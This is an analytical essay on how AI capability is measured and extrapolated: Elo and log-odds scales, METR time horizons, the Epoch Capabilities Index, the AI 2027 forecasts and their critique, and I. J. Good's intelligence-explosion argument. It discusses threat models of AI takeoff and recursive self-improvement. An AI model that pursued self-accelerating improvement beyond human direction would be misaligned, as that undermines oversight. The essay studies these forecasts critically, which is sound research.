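Kelly (2017) rejected the single axis. He objected to graphs, such as those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that run from a small animal up to a genius as if intelligence had one scale, like loudness in decibels. Zoologists have no single scale for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thought that every mind combines many kinds of thinking, that engineering trade-offs prevent any one mind from being best at all of them, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

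The last step doesn't follow. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses baseball as a counterexample. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all three, so they are better players however those skills are weighted. The weights matter when each side leads at something. If one model scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, and another scores 60 and 70, both average 65, and any change in the relative weights puts one of them ahead.

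*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes AI that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that, even where it is strong, makes errors few people would make. It concludes that reducing general intelligence to one linear quantity is always arbitrary. The recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list fit this description. They include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. People can check all of these results fairly mechanically. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off on tasks without them.

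Ranking AI models against each other is easier than ranking them against humans. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, fitted a single ability number per model to its own data and compared the resulting ranking with that of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a different mix of tests. The two rankings broadly agreed across 74 models. This is much like Chollet's fitness factor, since newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. The agreement justifies using a single number to compare models of this period, but not to place a human on the same scale.

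An argument about self-improvement needs only a scale of ability at AI research, not one of general intelligence. Each skill is weighted by how much it speeds up that research. This scale meets Chollet's demand for a stated range of tasks and makes Kelly's squirrel example irrelevant. A natural unit would be the factor by which a system multiplies the pace of research. But the scale supports a narrower conclusion. Even if it shows that AI research will accelerate, a separate argument is needed to show that the resulting systems will also be good at persuasion, robotics or running a company.

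### From ranks to numbers

Hardly anyone disputes the ranking of chess players, because they play each other, but it still has the numbering problem. The usual measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. In general, the odds are 10^(D/400), where D is the difference in rating.

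Suppose a program starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes, and gains 50 Elo points a year. After one year the odds in its favour are 10^(50/400), or about 1.33 to 1. The odds grow by about 33% a year, so they double about every 2.4 years.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
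| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the Elo rating rises in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially, and the share of points follows the upper half of an S-curve. Ord explains that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, where the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A paper reporting that computer chess has improved "only linearly" is therefore describing Elo ratings, and could as accurately have reported exponential growth in the odds.

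Chess programs improved by close to fifty rating points a year. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on a Swedish rating list stood at 1631 in 1984, and by 2005 the leading program had passed human level. If human level means Garry Kasparov's peak rating of 2851, the average gain was about 58 points a year.

Whether tenfold annual growth in effective compute makes ability grow linearly or exponentially also depends on how ability is measured. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a rating like Elo, the rating grows linearly while the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so two people can describe the growth differently and still agree on the facts. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress in AI, Kurzweil replied that each new level in a hierarchy of thought takes exponentially more computation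 and complexity, so exponential effort adds levels at a steady pace. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. But a level is only a rank, so adding levels steadily could bring small or enormous gains in what the machine can do.

Once a scale is fixed, the shape of growth on it can be studied empirically, but the evidence can still mislead. Genewein and colleagues take the accelerating scores on many benchmarks as a sign that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly. Benchmark scores are usually percentages, however. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly, the percentage rises faster and faster until it reaches 50%, then more and more slowly. Steady progress on an Elo-like scale would therefore produce accelerating scores on hard new tests.

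### How researchers build the time horizon and the ECI

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures ability in units that anyone can understand, hours of human work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method and reanalyse METR's data. METR assembled 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier, each with an automatic scorer. Software engineers attempted them against the clock, typically about four times per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. Each AI model then tried the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

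log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is the rate at which the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The log-odds are zero at that length, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The horizon does not depend on how long the AI takes.

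If β is 0.69, for example, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds at four fifths of quarter-hour tasks, two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

As in the chess formula, ability appears in the exponent, so if α rises by the same amount each year and β stays constant, the horizon grows exponentially. The exponential in METR's plot corresponds to a straight line on the log-odds scale.

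Human time gives the horizon a real zero and a real unit, which is an advantage over Elo. METR's formula also assumes that equal ratios of time are equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, and predicted held-out results better. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the overall exponential trend. But GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so its successors passed through the flat region, where some of their rapid growth came from longer tasks that were hardly harder for AI than shorter ones.

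Epoch AI gave up the familiar unit to combine many more tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced Epoch's method, which comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. Each model gets an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the gap between the two. Each benchmark also has a number that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the expected scores fit the actual ones.

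To see how this joins tests from different years, suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 5% on a new one, while model B scores 95% and 50%. If both benchmarks separate models equally sharply, B leads A by 2.94 units of log-odds on each. Model C has taken only the new benchmark and scores 95%, which puts it 2.94 units above B and 5.89 above A. The old benchmark could hardly have separated B and C, because B was already close to the maximum score. Linking the tests depends on models such as B having taken both, and an error in a linking benchmark carries over into every later comparison.

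The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Epoch AI also uses each model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which adapts the index to computer-science research, instead uses ten points per unit of log-odds and sets the model Kimi K2.7 at 0. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) states that the zero and unit of its similar score are arbitrary. Percentages on such scales are meaningless, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C. Growth in points per year is meaningful, though, and it can speed up or slow down.

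An arbitrary zero also makes estimates of the growth exponent p unreliable. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose to test for runaway growth by estimating p from benchmark records, as the percentage rise in the speed of improvement for each 1% rise in capability. They set the zero of their scale at a chosen reference date and state that the estimate doesn't depend on how they weight the benchmarks or rescale the scores. But moving the zero changes the estimate. For example, p is 1 for ordinary exponential growth, dA/dt = A. If we add 9 to every score, the new score is 10 when A is 1. A 1% rise in the new score is then 0.1, which raises both A and the speed of improvement by 10%. The estimate of p at that point is 10, although growth is no faster than before.

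### What survives a change of scale

Ord worked out which features of a growth curve depend on the choice of measure, using the case where one measure is the logarithm of another. Taking the logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an ordinary exponential. Growth that is super-exponential on one measure can therefore be merely exponential on another, even though both describe the same machines.

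A mathematical singularity appears on both linear and logarithmic scales, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity at the same date. The question of whether self-improving AI is heading for a vertical asymptote therefore depends less on measurement than the question of whether its growth is faster than exponential.

If a quantity grows hyperbolically, a laboratory that tracks its logarithm would get almost no warning of the singularity from the height of the curve. For example, the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) goes to infinity at year 10. Its natural logarithm is 0.7 at year 5, 2.3 at year 9 and 4.6 at year 9.9, and about five minutes before the end it has reached only 13.8.

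The result also requires the two measures to be similar, which Ord defines as neither being able to grow without limit unless the other does. A percentage can't be similar to an unlimited quantity, and when measures are dissimilar, a singularity in one can be an ordinary event in the other. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity" because it comes from how somebody measures AI progress. The term is from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

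His example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system does one task an hour and fails at 10% of them, and its developers cut the failure rate by two percentage points a year. The mean time between failures starts at 10 hours, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four years, and becomes infinite in the fifth. These figures lie on a hyperbola, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

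Ord thinks an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, but only of the kinds in METR's collection. A system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples or be creative, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

METR's formula makes an infinite horizon even easier to reach than Ord suggests. In its original version, each model has its own α and β. If α stays at 3, the model succeeds at 95% of one-minute tasks, whatever its β. With β at 0.6, its horizon is 32 minutes. At 0.3 the horizon is 17 hours, and at 0.1 it is about 2,000 years. When β reaches zero, the horizon is infinite, though the model still fails one task in twenty. It has not improved at short tasks, but long tasks are no longer harder for it. An upward bend on a logarithmic plot of time horizons, the expected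 sign of super-exponential growth, could therefore come from a falling β with no acceleration in α.

Changing the scale of the vertical axis doesn't change the date on which a curve crosses a threshold, as long as the new scale keeps the same ranking, because the threshold is rescaled along with the curve. If a system passes the best human chess player in a given year when measured by rating, it also does so in that year when measured by odds of winning. Arguments based on crossing dates therefore need only a ranking and don't depend on the choice of numerical scale.

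### The human-level line

The vertical axis has no units in Bostrom's well-known figure of a takeoff, from *Superintelligence* (2014). An S-shaped curve climbs through several thresholds. The first is a human baseline, which he defined as a representative adult with the information and technical aids available in developed countries, fixed at their 2014 level. The combined intellectual ability of all humanity is higher, and "strong superintelligence" is far above that. The curve also passes a crossover point, after which most of the system's improvement comes from the system itself. The takeoff lasts from the first threshold to the last, which is measured along the time axis, so the steepness of the drawn curve doesn't matter.

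Machine abilities are uneven, so the start of Bostrom's takeoff is a period, perhaps a long one, rather than a single moment. Machines passed the human baseline in arithmetic generations ago, and according to Princeton CITP's essay, they are likely to pass it in other respects one at a time. A system could exceed all of humanity at one kind of work before matching an ordinary adult at another.

How long machine intelligence takes to pass through human level depends partly on how wide the human range is. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay in the collection Read the Sequences, contrasts two diagrams of intelligence. The first runs from the village idiot to Einstein, which is how the scale seems in everyday life because people deal socially only with other people. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the two humans next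 to each other and the line continuing far to the right. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises Bostrom, who agreed with Yudkowsky that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

Tim Urban's two-part essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), on his blog Wait But Why, used cartoons to bring these ideas to a very large audience. One shows a stick figure standing at the foot of a nearly vertical curve of human progress. Two others show an ant, a bird, a chimpanzee, a dumb human and Einstein on a ladder of intelligence. They are spread out in the first, while in the second the two humans are close together and AI rises quickly past both. In an accompanying story, a machine reaches the understanding of a four-year-old and within hours is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

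That figure has no meaning without a scale. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest a person has reached. The best player's rating is 3.6 times the beginner's, but the odds of the best player beating the beginner are 10^(2082/400), or about 160,000 to 1. By that measure, the best human is about as far above a beginner as Urban's superintelligence is above humanity.

Whether the range of human intelligence is "narrow" also depends on what is measured. All human brains have nearly identical anatomy compared with a mouse's, but Einstein contributed far more to physics than most people. One of Yudkowsky's own listeners told him that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". A LessWrong commenter, bob unwin9, suggested a compromise. He said that Einstein and the village idiot share the abilities people acquire without effort, such as grammar and a sense of what others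 are thinking, but may be very far apart in deliberate reasoning, which depends on skills that a culture built up over a long time.

The diagram also assumes plenty of room to the right of Einstein. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Brundage quotes, thought AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may also face. He said this could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours.

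The research group AI Impacts asked how many years machines took to cross the human range, which avoids having to measure its width. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, took about 49 years to become superhuman, and kept improving for at least another 11. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman. The times for other tasks vary more. AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional in the video game StarCraft, but only three from an untrained to a trained person's level at classifying the ImageNet photographs.

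These records count against the forecast people usually draw from the diagram, that a machine at the bottom of the human range will reach the top almost at once. Chess programs spent most of their history within the human range. The records are weaker evidence about the diagram itself, because a mouse can't play chess, so we can't use them to compare the distance from mouse to beginner with the distance from beginner to champion. Yudkowsky could also reply that chess programs were narrow tools and that his scale is about general minds.

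Language models are a better test of that reply, and in mathematics they crossed the human range quickly. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH test of school competition problems in 2021, they reported that a computer-science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in mid-2022. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a sample of the problems in late 2024, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on the Olympiad's own problems. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2026 that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Models went from the doctoral student's level to producing research manuscripts in about four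 years.

Part of the difference from chess is that inputs now grow faster. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, it increases about 400 million times over the 49 years for chess, before counting any improvement in chess algorithms. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year increases 10,000 times over the four years for mathematics. By this rough count, the human range was still far narrower in mathematics than in chess, which gives Yudkowsky some support.

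Even so, four years is much longer than Urban's few hours. The models also did not cross the human range in every ability at once. They reached research-level mathematics while they still trailed ordinary people at other things. People also directed the research on the models throughout. A narrow human range would not be enough for a machine to go from village idiot to Einstein in an afternoon. The machine would also have to speed up its own improvement enormously while it was still near the bottom of that range.

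## Extending a measured trend into the future

Most forecasts that extend a curve of AI ability now use METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The series goes back to 2019, so a forecaster can fit a line, choose a threshold such as a month's work, and read off the date when the line reaches it. That date depends on which years the line is fitted to, how accurately METR has measured the newest models' time horizons, and what shape of curve the forecaster assumes.

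### Three doubling times from one series

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170, and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold a year, respectively.

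The slope also depends on the tasks. The new collection lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though METR was measuring mostly the same models. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may explain some of the early fast growth, but growth remained fast above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, a doubling every 97 days.

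The 12-hour figure is a corrected estimate. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made each model's success curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so for strong models it reached 50% success at too long a task length. METR (2026) removed the penalty, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected values as 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 (interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours).

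That interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had human timings for only 5of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. In a strange example from METR, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task under 15 minutes instead of occasionally failing one. The better record on easy tasks allows a steeper curve, which crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

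In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a warning to the series' page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two months of growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give about 15, 16.5 or 19 hours at the three doubling times, so a measurement of "at least 16" hardly distinguishes between them.

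METR replaced the chart in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set of tasks includes far longer and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which is the difficulty for forecasters.

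### Reading a date from the line

A working month is about 167 hours. To reach that from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the projected date is 3.8 doubling times after that. The last column of the table repeats the calculation from both ends of the interval for Opus 4.6.

| Trend | Doubling time | 167 hours, starting from 12 | Starting from 60.6 or 5.3 hours |
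|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | November 2026 to October 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | August 2026 to November 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | June 2026 to April 2027 |

The choice of trend moves the date by 13 months, and uncertainty about a single model moves it by 15 months even if the middle trend is exactly right.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the trend's slope, but it shifts the projected date by a fixed amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons are less stable, since an error as large as the usual difference between two human test-takers moves them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling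 time of 131 days. The check can't rule out one bias that would affect the slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Requiring more reliability has a larger effect. Opus 4.6 can complete tasks of only a little over an hour 80% of the time, so month-long tasks at that standard are about seven doublings away. On the 131-day trend, models would reach that point in late summer 2028 instead of June 2027.

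Crossing the 167-hour line would also mean less than it sounds. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and the people whose times served as the baseline started without background knowledge, like new employees. A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies widely between them. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. In a note for METR (2026) on the limitations of the 2025 paper, one of its lead researchers wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using data from OpenAI and Google about their own work to argue that extensions of METR's chart greatly exaggerate the real research tasks that AI can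 do.

### Doublings that get shorter

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding work of the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. One version of the model extended METR's series until the horizon was long enough for such a system. That version gave a little under half the weight to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

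Some forecasters expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double at shorter and shorter intervals, for three reasons. First, going from one-day to two-day tasks may require new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, but someone who can manage a one-year project probably already has most of the skills needed for a two-year project. Second, an AI that matched the best people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. Third, growth in 2024 had been faster than the long-run average.

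If the first doubling takes time T, the next ones take 0.9T, 0.81T and so on. These times add up to 10T, so the horizon goes to infinity 10T after the first doubling begins. This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent p of about 1.15 in the general growth equation.

A steady exponential and a curve with shrinking doubling times give similar dates in the near term but diverge later. If both start from 12 hours in February 2026 with a first doubling of 131 days, the exponential reaches a working month in June 2027, and the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches it in April 2027. The second curve reaches ten working years, or 20,000 hours, in July 2028 and goes to infinity in September 2029, before the exponential reaches ten working years in December 2029.

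In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A central complaint was that the super-exponential curve gives almost the same answer regardless of the data. AI 2027 used a doubling time of about four and a half months, so its curve goes to infinity after 45 months whether AI today can do an hour of human work or a nanosecond of it. Because the forecast hardly depends on present ability, it isn't really an extension of a measured trend.

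titotal also objected that the curve doesn't fit the past. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, each earlier one must have taken longer. Going back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to GPT-2's roughly two seconds would then take nearly eight years, but OpenAI released GPT-2 only six years earlier. And no measurement supported the figure of 10% over 5% or 2%, which would put the infinity much later.

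Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted that the model contained mistakes, agreed to fix most of them and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They stood by their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better model. They are right that anyone making plans needs some estimate, but the lack of a better model doesn't answer titotal's objection that the simulations made a judgement about the future look like a result.

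The later revisions support titotal. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier and put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The trend in METR's measurements had not slowed before the first revision, so the three-year delay came mainly from an assumption about how much AI speeds up research, which the series doesn't measure.

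The argument about infinite horizons is stronger than the 10% figure, but it doesn't help much in predicting dates. It implies that the horizon curve must bend upward before AI matches people at tasks of every length, but it is compatible with that happening in 2027 or 2060.

### An S-curve through the same points

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-curve to METR's data, using the horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing when they published in February 2026. They offered the S-curve as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, not a refutation of it.

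Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they measured error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same whether a model's horizon is five minutes or three hours. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in minutes. On the old tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 173 minutes. A 20% miss is about one minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for the newer model, and squaring makes the second error count roughly a thousand times as much. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve.

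Those last few models rose in nearly a straight line when plotted in minutes, from 94 for o3 in April 2025 to 138 for GPT-5 in August and 173 in November. The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so a fit in minutes puts the inflection there. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the S-curve had an extra parameter and was fitted to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

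This curve is easy to test because it has a ceiling, at twice its height at the inflection. METR's values for models from around June 2025 were 86 to 109 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks, though the interval reached down to 110. Its later value for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 3.6 times the ceiling. The new tasks give somewhat higher values for recent models, but raising the ceiling by the 55% that GPT-5 gained brings it only to 310 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 318 minutes, and Mythos Preview is further above the ceiling.

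Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model, which learns from large amounts of text. The other represents reasoning, the training to work through problems step by step that OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. The fitted base-model curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

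Both forecasts turned out too low. A seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, gives less than four hours for February 2026, which is below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR also found in November that growth on some tasks was still exponential, which is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer.

### When S-curves add up to an exponential

These failures don't refute the general objection that nothing grows exponentially forever. Modis bases it on natural growth, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point about technology in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They observe that every other technology has followed an S-curve, and that when one levels off, sometimes a new one takes over and sometimes there is a hard limit.

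METR's data can't rule out an approaching limit. A logistic curve equals E/(1 + E/K), where E is the exponential it started on and K is the ceiling. At the inflection point E equals K, so the logistic is half the exponential. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so the newest model could be at the midpoint of a logistic curve and its measurement could still be consistent with exponential growth. METR gives this uncertainty as a reason not to fit a logistic, since small changes in data from the early part of the curve produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

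Once growth slows, an exponential and a logistic soon become easy to tell apart. Two doubling times after the midpoint, the exponential E has reached 4K and the logistic only 0.8K, a fivefold gap. On the 131-day trend, that takes less than nine months. A plateau in METR's series would therefore be visible within a year of the midpoint, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure it.

The usual reply is Kurzweil's argument about computing, which Fisher and Severini describe as a cascade of S-curves. If new technologies arrive at regular intervals, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, total performance rises tenfold per interval on average, and a logarithmic plot shows a slightly wavy straight line.

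Ge and colleagues prove a related theorem for technologies that multiply each other's effects. For example, the product of five logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at five times the rate of a single curve, then at four times that rate once the first curve levels off, then three, two and one, until it reaches a plateau. This happens because a product's growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each factor grows at a nearly constant rate until its inflection and then almost stops.

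The theorem thus supports the reply only up to the first inflection. With a fixed number of technologies, growth slows in steps. To keep the rate constant, a new technology has to start rising each time an old one levels off. Whether someone extends METR's line or predicts a plateau therefore depends on whether they expect new technologies to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues leave that judgment to people who know the field, because fitting a curve to past horizons cannot show how many good ideas remain.

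### What a good fit shows

METR's original exponential had an R² of 0.98, meaning that release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but its predictions were too low within a year. Doubling every 196 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives 3.4 hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, with an interval that started at 5.3. A four-month doubling time would have given about 7 hours, well within that interval. Kwa and colleagues had thought such an acceleration possible, but had only a few models to support it. Six years of data with an excellent fit were a worse guide than the last year or so, much as two thousand years of population estimates had been for von Foerster.

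A fit can rule out shapes that clearly miss the points. METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to the models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. This is good evidence against linear growth in hours. It is also evidence against a hyperbola that bends sharply within the period, but provides little evidence for or against one that bends gently.

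Suppose each doubling of a quantity takes 5% less time than the last, so that the quantity becomes infinite after 20 times the length of the first doubling. Someone who measures it perfectly for twelve doublings and fits a straight line to the logarithms gets an R² of 0.993. At the date when the real quantity becomes infinite, the line gives a finite value about 13 doublings above the last measurement. Real measurements are much noisier than this, so METR's R² of 0.98 isn't enough to tell an exponential from a gentle hyperbola.

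A high R² is also easy to achieve when a series rises several-thousandfold, because almost any steadily rising curve accounts for most of the variation. The remaining errors are more informative if they have a pattern. If the doubling time had been constant, the models METR tested would fall randomly on either side of the long-run line. Instead, the doubling time is shorter for periods that start later, so a single exponential doesn't describe 2019 to 2026 very well.

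### One bend or continuing acceleration

Two explanations fit that pattern. Growth may have switched once, around 2024, from a slow exponential to a faster one, perhaps because of reasoning training, in which case the doubling time should now stay constant. Or the doubling time may be shrinking continually, as in the super-exponential version of *AI 2027*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a second series for testing this. Both the ECI and the time horizon are built on log-odds, so a steady gain in ECI points corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the horizon. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and around 15 points a year afterward, an increase of about 90%. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months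 later, a gain of about 16 points a year. Among released models, then, growth in the best score sped up once and has been close to steady for about two years.

Results from unreleased models suggest a different trend. Anthropic gave METR access to these results for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier rate is measured from March 2024, mostly after Epoch AI's bend, so this would be a further acceleration.

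In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why the two results differ. From the released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out because they continue the steeper line. If he is right, a chart of released models shows an acceleration only after a delay.

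One company's trend can differ from the frontier's, because a developer that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than the best available model simply by catching up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports other reservations from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look fast by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

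The disagreement should be resolved fairly soon. If Anthropic's internal models are typical of the leading companies, the best score among released models should start rising by well over 20 points a year as those models and their rivals are released. If the rise stays near 15 points a year, the acceleration was probably confined to one company or to its own index. A year at the higher rate could still be another one-time increase in the pace, and doubling times would have to shorten again after that to favour a curve on which they keep shrinking.

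## The argument that machines will design better machines

Nearly all the measurements come from years when people did most of the research, so they can't settle what happens once machines take it over. The oldest case for an intelligence explosion uses no measurements at all. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, reasoned from the definition of an "ultraintelligent" machine. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* has five steps:

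1. Engineers will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

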